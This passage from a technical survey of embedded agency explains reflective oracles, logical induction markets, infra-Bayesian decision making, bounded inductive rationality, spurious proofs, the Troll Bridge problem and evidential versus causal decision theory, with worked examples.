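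They ask for a list that meets two conditions. It must contain every computable universe, and it must contain every universe that results from placing agents who use this list in a computable environment. They also want it to contain as little else as possible, since universes that no program can compute are there only to satisfy the second condition. Reflective oracles give one such list. Meulemans and colleagues also construct another with a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. A question to it consists of a history $x$, a possible next bit $b$ and a number $p$, and asks:

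$$\text{Is } \rho(b \mid x) > p\,?$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's predictor, a weighted mixture of all the universes that suitable machines with this oracle can generate. The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on $\rho$, $\rho$ depends on the machines, and the machines depend on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists.

With this solution, an agent that predicts with $\rho$ has a grain of truth about the universe it lives in, even if that universe contains other agents that predict with $\rho$. Its forecasts of its percepts and its own actions converge to the correct probabilities along the history it actually experiences. An agent predicting another agent that is predicting it doesn't need to work through infinitely many levels, because every level uses the same $\rho$.

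The two oracles have different drawbacks. A reflective oracle can arbitrarily divide the probability that a machine never halts, so the mixture contains some arbitrary numbers. The new oracle leaves that probability out, which makes $\rho$ more like the ordinary universal prior. But all agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. For each bit of output, the machines must also fix a limit on the number of oracle queries before making any. As a result, the agents can plan any chosen number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

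In both versions the universe includes the agent's behaviour, but the oracle is not a physical object in it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and modelled the agent as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

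### The price of the oracle

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They point out that it is in one respect easier to compute than the original AIXI agent, because its behaviour is limit-computable, which no one has shown for exact AIXI.

But the theory describes the agent as it would be after a program's successive guesses about it had settled. The agent can ask the oracle about a computation of any length and get the answer in a single step. Wyeth and Hutter call this reliance on unbounded computation the main, serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. Much of what a real agent could gain by rewriting itself is speed, which is worth nothing to an agent that never has to wait for a result. Emmy has her own source code but limited time, so she has to act while many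 of the computations that would tell her what she will do are still running.

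## The view that an agent should hold unfinished beliefs about itself

On a fourth view of self-models, Emmy should treat her next choice as the output of a program she has only partly run. She can assign probabilities to the possible outputs, and these should improve as she calculates.

### Uncertainty about a calculation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations one has not finished. In its example, you know which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The input might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case your uncertainty is empirical and you can't resolve it by thinking. Or you might know the input but not have done the calculation, such as finding whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. That uncertainty is logical,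 and thought alone can resolve it.

Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because every statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

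Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. If someone's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can do the same to anyone who hasn't calculated it, so by this standard everyone with an unfinished calculation is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit the time he has to calculate.

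### A market in mathematical sentences

"Logical Induction" describes a market that lists a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The price of sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$ is $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$. A slow process also publishes theorems. On day $n$, for example, the published list might contain everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters.

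The traders are programs. On day $n$, each trader outputs a rule for how many shares it will buy or sell at each possible set of prices. Its running time can grow only as fast as some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

A trader's holdings on day $n$ have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published by that day and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

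Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is on the published list, the trader risks its money, because its shares might be worthless. Once the theorem appears, the trader is certain to gain 50 cents on each new share, every day, forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep this price.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the list contains "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ has a proof, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Buying ten shares of each costs 5 dollars in total. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars.

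Traders like these force the prices to follow patterns before the published proofs confirm them. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, though no general proof of this exists. For each input $n$, let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence that the program outputs one of these three numbers. Running the program on $n$ proves $\varphi_n$, but the proofs may take 1 day, then 10, then 100 to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$, nevertheless approaches 1. If that price kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and then buy another, making a profit each time. And if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

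Levine applies this to programs that play games. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or acts as if it had no information about the opponent, but a logical inductor can assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search for a proof continues. An agent can assign a probability to its own next action in the same way.

### Finding the prices

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. As with public forecasts, a fixed point resolves the circle. Take a single trader, and let $T(V)[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ that it orders at prices $V$, with sales counting as negative. Now adjust every price by the rule

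$$V(\varphi)\;\mapsto\;\max\bigl(0,\,\min(1,\;V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi])\bigr).$$

The rule adds a number of shares to a price, which is odd, but only the rule's fixed points matter. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the trader either orders nothing, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0, and can't make money in any of these cases. The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists.

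For example, suppose a trader orders $10(0.8 - x)$ shares of some sentence when the price is $x$. If the price starts at 0, the rule moves it to 1, then back to 0, and so on for ever. But at 0.8 the trader orders nothing, so 0.8 is a fixed point. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions, rather than applying the rule repeatedly, until it finds prices at which the trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. The trader's gains over all days then total at most a dollar.

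This handles one trader, but there are infinitely many, so the algorithm combines them into a single large trader. It lists all the efficient traders and makes copies of each with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, where a copy can never lose more than its budget. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-k-b}$, so together the copies can lose at most 2 dollars. If any one trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually far exceed the others' losses, and the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the combined trader gains at most a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

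### A sentence about its own price

By the diagonal lemma, there is for each day $n$ a sentence $\chi_n$ that is provably equivalent to a statement about its own price:

$$\chi_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < p.$$

Let $p$ be 0.8, so that $\chi_n$ amounts to "my price today is below 80 cents". Anyone who must give a definite verdict gets it wrong. A price of 1 makes the sentence false and a price of 0 makes it true, just as the agent $D$ went right whenever its forecaster said left. With prices in between, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)$ approaches $p$. The argument runs as follows:

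1. Suppose the price is below 79 cents on infinitely many days. On each of those days the sentence is true, so a trader who buys a share gains at least 21 cents once the theorem appears on the list. By waiting for each result before risking more, the trader can repeat this for ever and exploit the market.
2. Suppose the price is above 81 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is then false on those days, and a trader who sells a share gains at least 81 cents each time.
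3. So the price is outside the range from 79 to 81 cents on only finitely many days. The same holds for any narrower range around 80 cents, so the price approaches 80 cents.

A difficulty remains at 80 cents. At exactly that price the sentence is false and sellers profit, but a millionth of a cent lower it is true and buyers profit. A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other would always win, and no price would stop it from trading. This is why a trader's orders have to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the traders as seeing prices with only finite precision.

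Each $\chi_n$ is still either true or false. Anyone with enough time can calculate the price on day $n$ to many decimal places and see which side of 80 cents it falls on. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can find a bias to exploit. A reflective oracle deals with such cases by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor's prices are the output of an ordinary deterministic program. The prices look random only because the traders have limited ability to predict that program.

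### Beliefs about present and later beliefs

A logical inductor prices most sentences about its own prices much more accurately than it prices $\chi_n$. The introspection theorem applies to any sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$ that a program can quickly write down, and any bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that it can quickly work out from the prices. On day $n$, the price of the sentence "$a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n$" is close to 1 if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ is inside the bounds by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside them by more than a small margin. The margin and the error both shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem does not cover prices within that margin of a bound, which is where the price of $\chi_n$ ends up.

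Other theorems relate today's prices to those of a later day $f(n)$. One is that today's price is approximately the price that the market expects on the later day:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\bigr].$$

If an agent with such beliefs expects to be convinced of something tomorrow, it is already convinced of it.

The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, it states that

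$$\mathbb{P}_n\bigl(\varphi_n \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as $n$ grows". If the agent supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of something, then on that supposition it is about 95 per cent sure now, or more. Löb's theorem stops Peano Arithmetic from proving "if I prove $S$, then $S$ is true" for every $S$. The self-trust theorem gives a logical inductor something close to this in terms of probabilities.

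The word "roughly" stands in for a necessary condition. Let $\varphi_n$ be "the price of this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If you suppose that its later price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so you should give it a probability near 0, not 0.5. The exact theorem avoids this case by replacing the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past $p$. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still expect them to mislead on paradoxical sentences. This does not settle whether such trust is enough for an agent that rewrites its own code.

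A logical inductor also becomes confident that its axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any given length. It doesn't need a proof of this, whereas DupocBot's cooperation with some opponents depended on how short such a proof could be. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ symbols or fewer" approaches 1. The price of "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", with no limit on length, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it.

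### What holds only in the limit

These theorems describe what the prices approach and imply almost nothing about the prices on any particular day. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because changes on finitely many days don't matter. Early prices need not behave like probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues note that on day 17 the price of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" might be 12 cents while that of $\psi$ alone is 1 cent. The probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$, calculated by dividing the first price by the second, would then be 1,200 per cent.

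There is also no general method for calculating how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that is still outside some margin after that margin's deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles strictly below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are provable, so no program can compute the deadlines. This holds for every logical inductor.

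*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. Garrabrant and colleagues don't deny this, and describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal". They defend it as an ideal, like Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run. In that theory, a predictor consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalises the complicated ones, and practical machine learning often uses similar methods. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that markets of simple traders would be as useful for reasoning about logic, but had not tested this.

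A more serious limitation for an agent that wants to predict itself may be that the theorems are about infinite sequences of similar sentences. They suit an agent that makes the same sort of choice again and again. An agent facing a single unusual decision needs a probability for only one sentence, and it can't direct the market's computation to that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no way of "thinking about what to think about".

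### Hypotheses that leave something out

Traders in this market don't have to bet on every sentence. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies this idea to observations of the world rather than mathematical sentences. A Bayesian forecaster works well if it gives the true hypothesis some nonzero probability (a "grain of truth"), but this usually requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. Kosoy instead allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Such an incomplete model is the set of all probability distributions with those features. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

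Kusum's rules for certain bits are simple cases, but Kosoy's theorem covers convex sets of any kind. For any list of incomplete models, some forecaster's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. The rest of the process can be arbitrarily complicated and can even react to the forecasts. An agent can therefore still learn whatever regularities its models describe when other agents around it read its forecasts.

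The proof again uses a market. For each model, Kosoy introduces gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecast conflicts with it. A fixed-point theorem provides forecasts at which the gamblers together make no profit, which also limits what any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true model, some gambler's winnings would exceed the limit. Kosoy does not analyse how much computation this takes, but points out that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses.

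A set of distributions doesn't by itself tell an agent what to do, because the same action can have a different expected reward under each member. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, judges an action by the worst member of the set. In the notation of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), the expected value of a quantity $f$ under a set $\Psi$ is

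$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

One of Kosoy's models makes a convenient example. An observation can be 0, 1 or 2, and all the model requires is that each has a probability of at least 0.1. This would fit any process seen through a faulty sensor that gives a completely random reading 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent can take a bet that pays 10 if the observation is 0, 4 if it is 1 and nothing if it is 2, or it can take a certain payment of 2. The worst distribution for the bet gives probability 0.8 to the observation that pays nothing:

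$$0.1\times 10 + 0.1\times 4 + 0.8\times 0 = 1.4.$$

The agent takes the certain 2. Someone who considered the three observations equally likely would value the bet at about 4.7 and take it.

This looks like excessive pessimism, since few environments are out to defeat the agent. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* has a reply, which is that a good learning algorithm will also exploit environments that aren't hostile. The agent assumes the worst within each model, but it can have many models, and more than one can be true. Suppose its list also includes a narrower model in which the observation is 0 with probability at least 0.5 and the others still have at least 0.1 each. Under that model the bet is worth at least

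$$0.5\times 10 + 0.1\times 4 + 0.4\times 0 = 5.4.$$

Regret is the amount by which an algorithm's rewards fall short of what the best action guarantees under a model. If an algorithm has low regret for every model on its list, its average reward is at least about as high as the best guarantee that any true model offers. So if the environment satisfies both models, the agent earns at least about 5.4 per round in the long run, not 2. It remains cautious only about what none of its true models settle. The reply is about averages over many rounds, though, and an agent that chooses only once has no time to learn that the narrower model is true.

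Researchers have also begun to compare such agents with standard methods. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) finds that they do better in the worst case, as its title states.

### A market in choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the market idea directly to choices. It starts with an agent choosing between a certain 0.6 and the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly. No one can do that, so the agent should presumably take the 0.6.

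Their second example involves self-reference. An agent chooses between an option that pays ½ for certain and one that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the certain ½, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent knows what each option is worth and always picks the better one. If it picks the certain ½, the other option is worth 1, so it should have picked that. If it picks the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should have taken the ½. Therefore, no agent that knows what both options are worth can choose the better one here.

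Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and, each time, both chooses an option and estimates its reward. Its hypotheses are simple programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
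- If a hypothesis goes on for ever promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to ignore it. The agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total by which the rewards fell short of the promises must grow without limit.

The hypothesis that always recommends the certain ½ and promises ½ is right every time, so the agent can ignore it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates are at least ½. By the first condition, its average reward must also be at least ½ in the long run. The other option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the certain ½ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The contradiction doesn't arise, because the agent never has to know what reward the other option would have given.

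Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, but each gets a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$th hypothesis. Suppose the second hypothesis keeps recommending the risky option and loses the last of its money in round 100. To outbid the honest hypothesis, it must save more than ½ from its allowance, which takes until about round 740. If it loses everything again, it must save until about round 5,500. The agent never stops testing bad advice, but the tests become so rare that they barely reduce its average reward.

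Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis within a certain time limit can't itself run within that limit. It needs slightly more computing time, so unlike reflective AIXI, it isn't one of its own hypotheses. This isn't a problem, because the theory only requires the agent to do as well as the simpler strategies can reliably achieve.

The theory's guarantees, like those of logical induction, apply only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that much stronger guarantees are impossible, and that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

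When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, they can settle into cooperation, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. But they can also settle arbitrarily close to any other mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than the reward of 1 it can guarantee itself by defecting, so the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that a more obvious design, in which an agent uses a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected reward, fails because the agent would need sensible probabilities for the outcomes of actions it is not going to take. In their own theory, the reward for an option the agent did not choose is undefined.

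## What would have followed from an action not taken

Most theories of choice can't leave that reward undefined, because in them an agent compares the consequences of all its possible actions, including those it won't take. Suppose Emmy has to press one of two buttons and knows enough about herself to work out that she will press the left one. She must still judge what would have happened if she had pressed the right one, even though her own knowledge rules out pressing it. Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened a counterfactual. An agent that can predict itself needs counterfactuals whose premises it can prove false.

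### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with about the easiest choice there is. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it wants is money. The agent $A$ and the universe $U$ are programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe returns whatever amount the agent takes, so $U=5$ if $A=5$, and $U=10$ if $A=10$. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

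$$(A=5 \to U=x)\;\land\;(A=10 \to U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Nobody would expect a proof that the five is worth more, so it seems that the agent must take the ten. But if the search is long enough, it takes the five. Let $S$ be the sentence

$$(A=5 \to U=5)\;\land\;(A=10 \to U=0).$$

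1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$. The agent finds it, and because 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so "$A=10$" is false. An "if" statement with a false first part is true, whatever its second part is. The second half of $S$ is therefore true as well.
4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves $\Box S \to S$.
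5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves $S$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The problem arises at step 3. In English, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" describes what would happen if the agent took the ten. In logic, the sentence is false only if the agent takes the ten and gets something, so it is true whenever the agent takes the five. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets a million" is then true for the same reason. DIMCID, the program that defected against everyone, acted on a misleading proof of the same kind.

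Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten after finding a proof whose conclusion is true only because the agent rejects the ten. More thinking doesn't help, since $S$ is true and nothing the agent learns will contradict it. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, here leads an agent to take the smaller bill. If the agent's proof search has a time limit, the argument needs the bounded version of the theorem, as it did for DupocBot.

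An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. It would normally value taking the ten by the probability of each result given that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, each of those probabilities is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A little uncertainty about its own action lets an agent divide by that action's probability, but the value it calculates may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 5, or right, which is worth 10. It is nearly certain to go left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would lower the outcome's value by 100. Given that it goes right, it has probably been damaged, so it values going right at $10 - 100 = -90$. It therefore goes left unless it is damaged, which is why only damage could send it right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and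 Fallenstein, 2015) adds that such an agent, supposing it takes the better action, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair, called the chicken rule, makes the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Suppose that Peano Arithmetic still proved $S$. The universe's code implies that taking the ten gives 10 and not 0, so Peano Arithmetic would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Since Peano Arithmetic proves only truths about programs, it doesn't prove $S$, and the agent takes the ten.

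The chicken rule guarantees by design something like Levi's condition that every option must remain a serious possibility, because the agent can never prove that it won't take an action, even when an onlooker can. The agent gives up some self-knowledge it could otherwise have had. The guarantee also depends on the agent's axioms being consistent. From inconsistent axioms, the agent could prove anything, including that it won't take the first action it checks, and the rule would then make it take that action, however harmful.

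The original design was slightly unfair because the agent took the ten by default but needed a proof to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant consider another repair, in which the agent searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first comparison it proves. This agent takes the ten because the true values of both bills follow from the universe's code in a few lines. But suppose the universe is instead a program that returns the same amounts after a long and complicated calculation. A proof of the true values now has to deal with that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and so may be shorter.

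Soares and Fallenstein describe a search ordered by outcome instead. The agent first looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome. If there is none, it tries the next best outcome, and so on, and it takes the first action it finds. Spurious proofs are harmless here because the agent takes the action that the proof is about. This makes the first part of the "if" statement true, so the outcome in the second part must follow. If there were a proof that taking the five gives 10, for example, the agent would take the five and get 5, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. No such proof exists, but there is an easy proof that taking the ten gives 10.

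This search has problems of its own. It is unlimited, which Soares and Fallenstein accept in a definition of the best choice but not in a practical program. It also needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and there may be no such proof in a world that involves chance. They also describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which an agent of this kind and a human each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets less than the human even though it is the better predictor.

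The search is also safe only when an agent uses it to judge its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Because the program provably never outputs "Medium", any statement of the form "if it outputs Medium, then..." is provable, including "if it outputs Medium, the result is 3". The search may therefore report that Medium is the program's best option. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

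An agent that faces the same choice many times can try its options instead of relying on proofs. In epsilon-exploration, it takes a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, an agent choosing between the two bills will pick the five at random in an average of one round out of 200. This costs it an average of 2.5 cents a round, and it will learn what each bill is worth. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case that has no bearing on the rest.

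By exploring, an agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly deserves punishment, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent tries it as an experiment. But if stealing became the agent's policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't offer it the job.

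### Troll Bridge

All these repairs fail on a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic, which the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is consistent | 10 |
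| The agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent stays where it is | 0 |

Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Suppose the agent searches from the best outcome down, as in the repair that Soares and Fallenstein describe. In this problem, that means the agent crosses if it can prove that crossing gives 10, and otherwise it stays and gets 0. In the following argument, which takes place within Peano Arithmetic, $C$ stands for "the agent crosses".

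1. Suppose that $C \to U=-10$ is provable, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved $C \to U=10$, so that is provable too.
3. The payoff can't be both 10 and −10. It is therefore provable that the agent does not cross.
4. But it is also provable that the agent does cross, because anyone can check the proof in step 2 and run the agent's code. Peano Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
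5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if $C \to U=-10$ is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent can therefore prove that crossing gives −10, and it stays where it is.

The decision not to cross is defensible, because the agent acts only on proofs, and the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove, by Gödel's theorem. The reasoning is harder to defend, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain of an explosion. As with the ten-dollar bill, the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" is true only because the agent never crosses.

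The decision is also wrong in a version with probabilities. The agent in this version assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It follows a form of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the payoffs tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

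Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and that the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since staying gives 0, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing gives −10 would make it true that crossing gives −10, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof. If the agent simply gave probability $p$ to crossing for the bad reason, it would value crossing at

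$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p,$$

and it would cross whenever $p$ was below one half. In fact it refuses however small $p$ is. It would still refuse if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the explosion would happen.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as a bad reason. The agent can then prove that if crossing provably gives −10, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the same conclusion follows. Even an agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor should eventually find the proof and stop crossing, though it might first cross safely for many rounds, collecting 10 each time. By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards will cross and keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough, though bad experiences while exploring may otherwise lead it to avoid the bridge.

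The agent's reasoning would be a mistake even without the troll, which may seem an unfair opponent because it punishes reasons rather than actions. Suppose a chess player sees that giving up her queen forces checkmate in four moves. It would be absurd for her to keep the queen on the grounds that only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the next three moves. The fact that bad players usually lose after such a move may be useful evidence when she can't see what follows. But she can't suppose that she makes the move, infer from this that she plays badly, and then reject the move for that reason.

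The two problems favour the view that an agent should not predict its own choice. AIXI treats its action as an input and proves nothing about it, so Löb's theorem does not apply, and AIXI takes the ten as soon as it has learned how the bills work. The inductively rational agent of Oesterheld and colleagues also learns to take the ten if it faces the choice repeatedly, because the hypothesis that predicts a reward of 10 for doing so is right every time. Agents that reason by proof need a special rule to get the ten, and with any of the rules above they fail to cross the bridge.

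### One's own act as evidence

An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. The agent goes wrong by reasoning about its own step as the onlooker does, as if it had observed the step rather than being about to choose it. Evidential decision theory recommends treating actions in this way. It values an action $a$ by the probabilities of the outcomes $o$ given that the agent takes it:

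$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about:

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\,u(o).$$

The notation $do(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the model sets the action to $a$. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one removes the arrows that lead into the action, sets the action to $a$, and follows the remaining arrows forward. A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$ is high while $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low}))$ is no higher than usual.

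An agent with a single prior over whole universes automatically assigns evidential values to its actions. When it considers an action, the hypotheses that predicted this action gain weight, and their forecasts about everything else then count for more. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Joint AIXI therefore follows a kind of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory deliberately. The theory allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory doesn't, and it suits present-day predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

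### A twin who probably acts alike

The standard test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. The payoffs are as before: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The players move once, at the same time, without communicating. Unlike FairBot, the agent can't read the other player's code. It knows only that, whichever move it makes, its twin will make the same move with probability $q$.

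If the agent cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability $q$ and defects otherwise. If the agent defects, the twin defects with probability $q$ and cooperates otherwise. The evidential values are therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{cooperate}) &= 2q + 0(1-q) = 2q,\\
V(\text{defect}) &= 1q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q.
\end{aligned}$$

If $q$ is the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, cooperation is better when $2q > 3 - 2q$, which means $q > \tfrac34$. With a perfect copy, cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1. If the twin makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection 1.2. At 70 per cent, cooperation is worth 1.4 and defection 1.6, so the agent defects.

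The causal calculation uses a fixed probability $p$ that the twin cooperates, because neither player's move affects the other's. Cooperation is then worth $2p$ and defection $2p+1$. Defection is better by 1 for every $p$, even against a perfect copy.

It is easy to misread the condition on $q$ as a condition on how friendly the twin is. Let $s$ be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and $t$ the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperation is then worth $2s$ and defection $1+2t$, so an evidential agent cooperates when

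$$s - t > \tfrac12.$$

The agent cooperates only if its own move is strong evidence about the twin's. If the twin cooperates 90 per cent of the time whatever the agent does, then $s - t = 0$ and the agent defects.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

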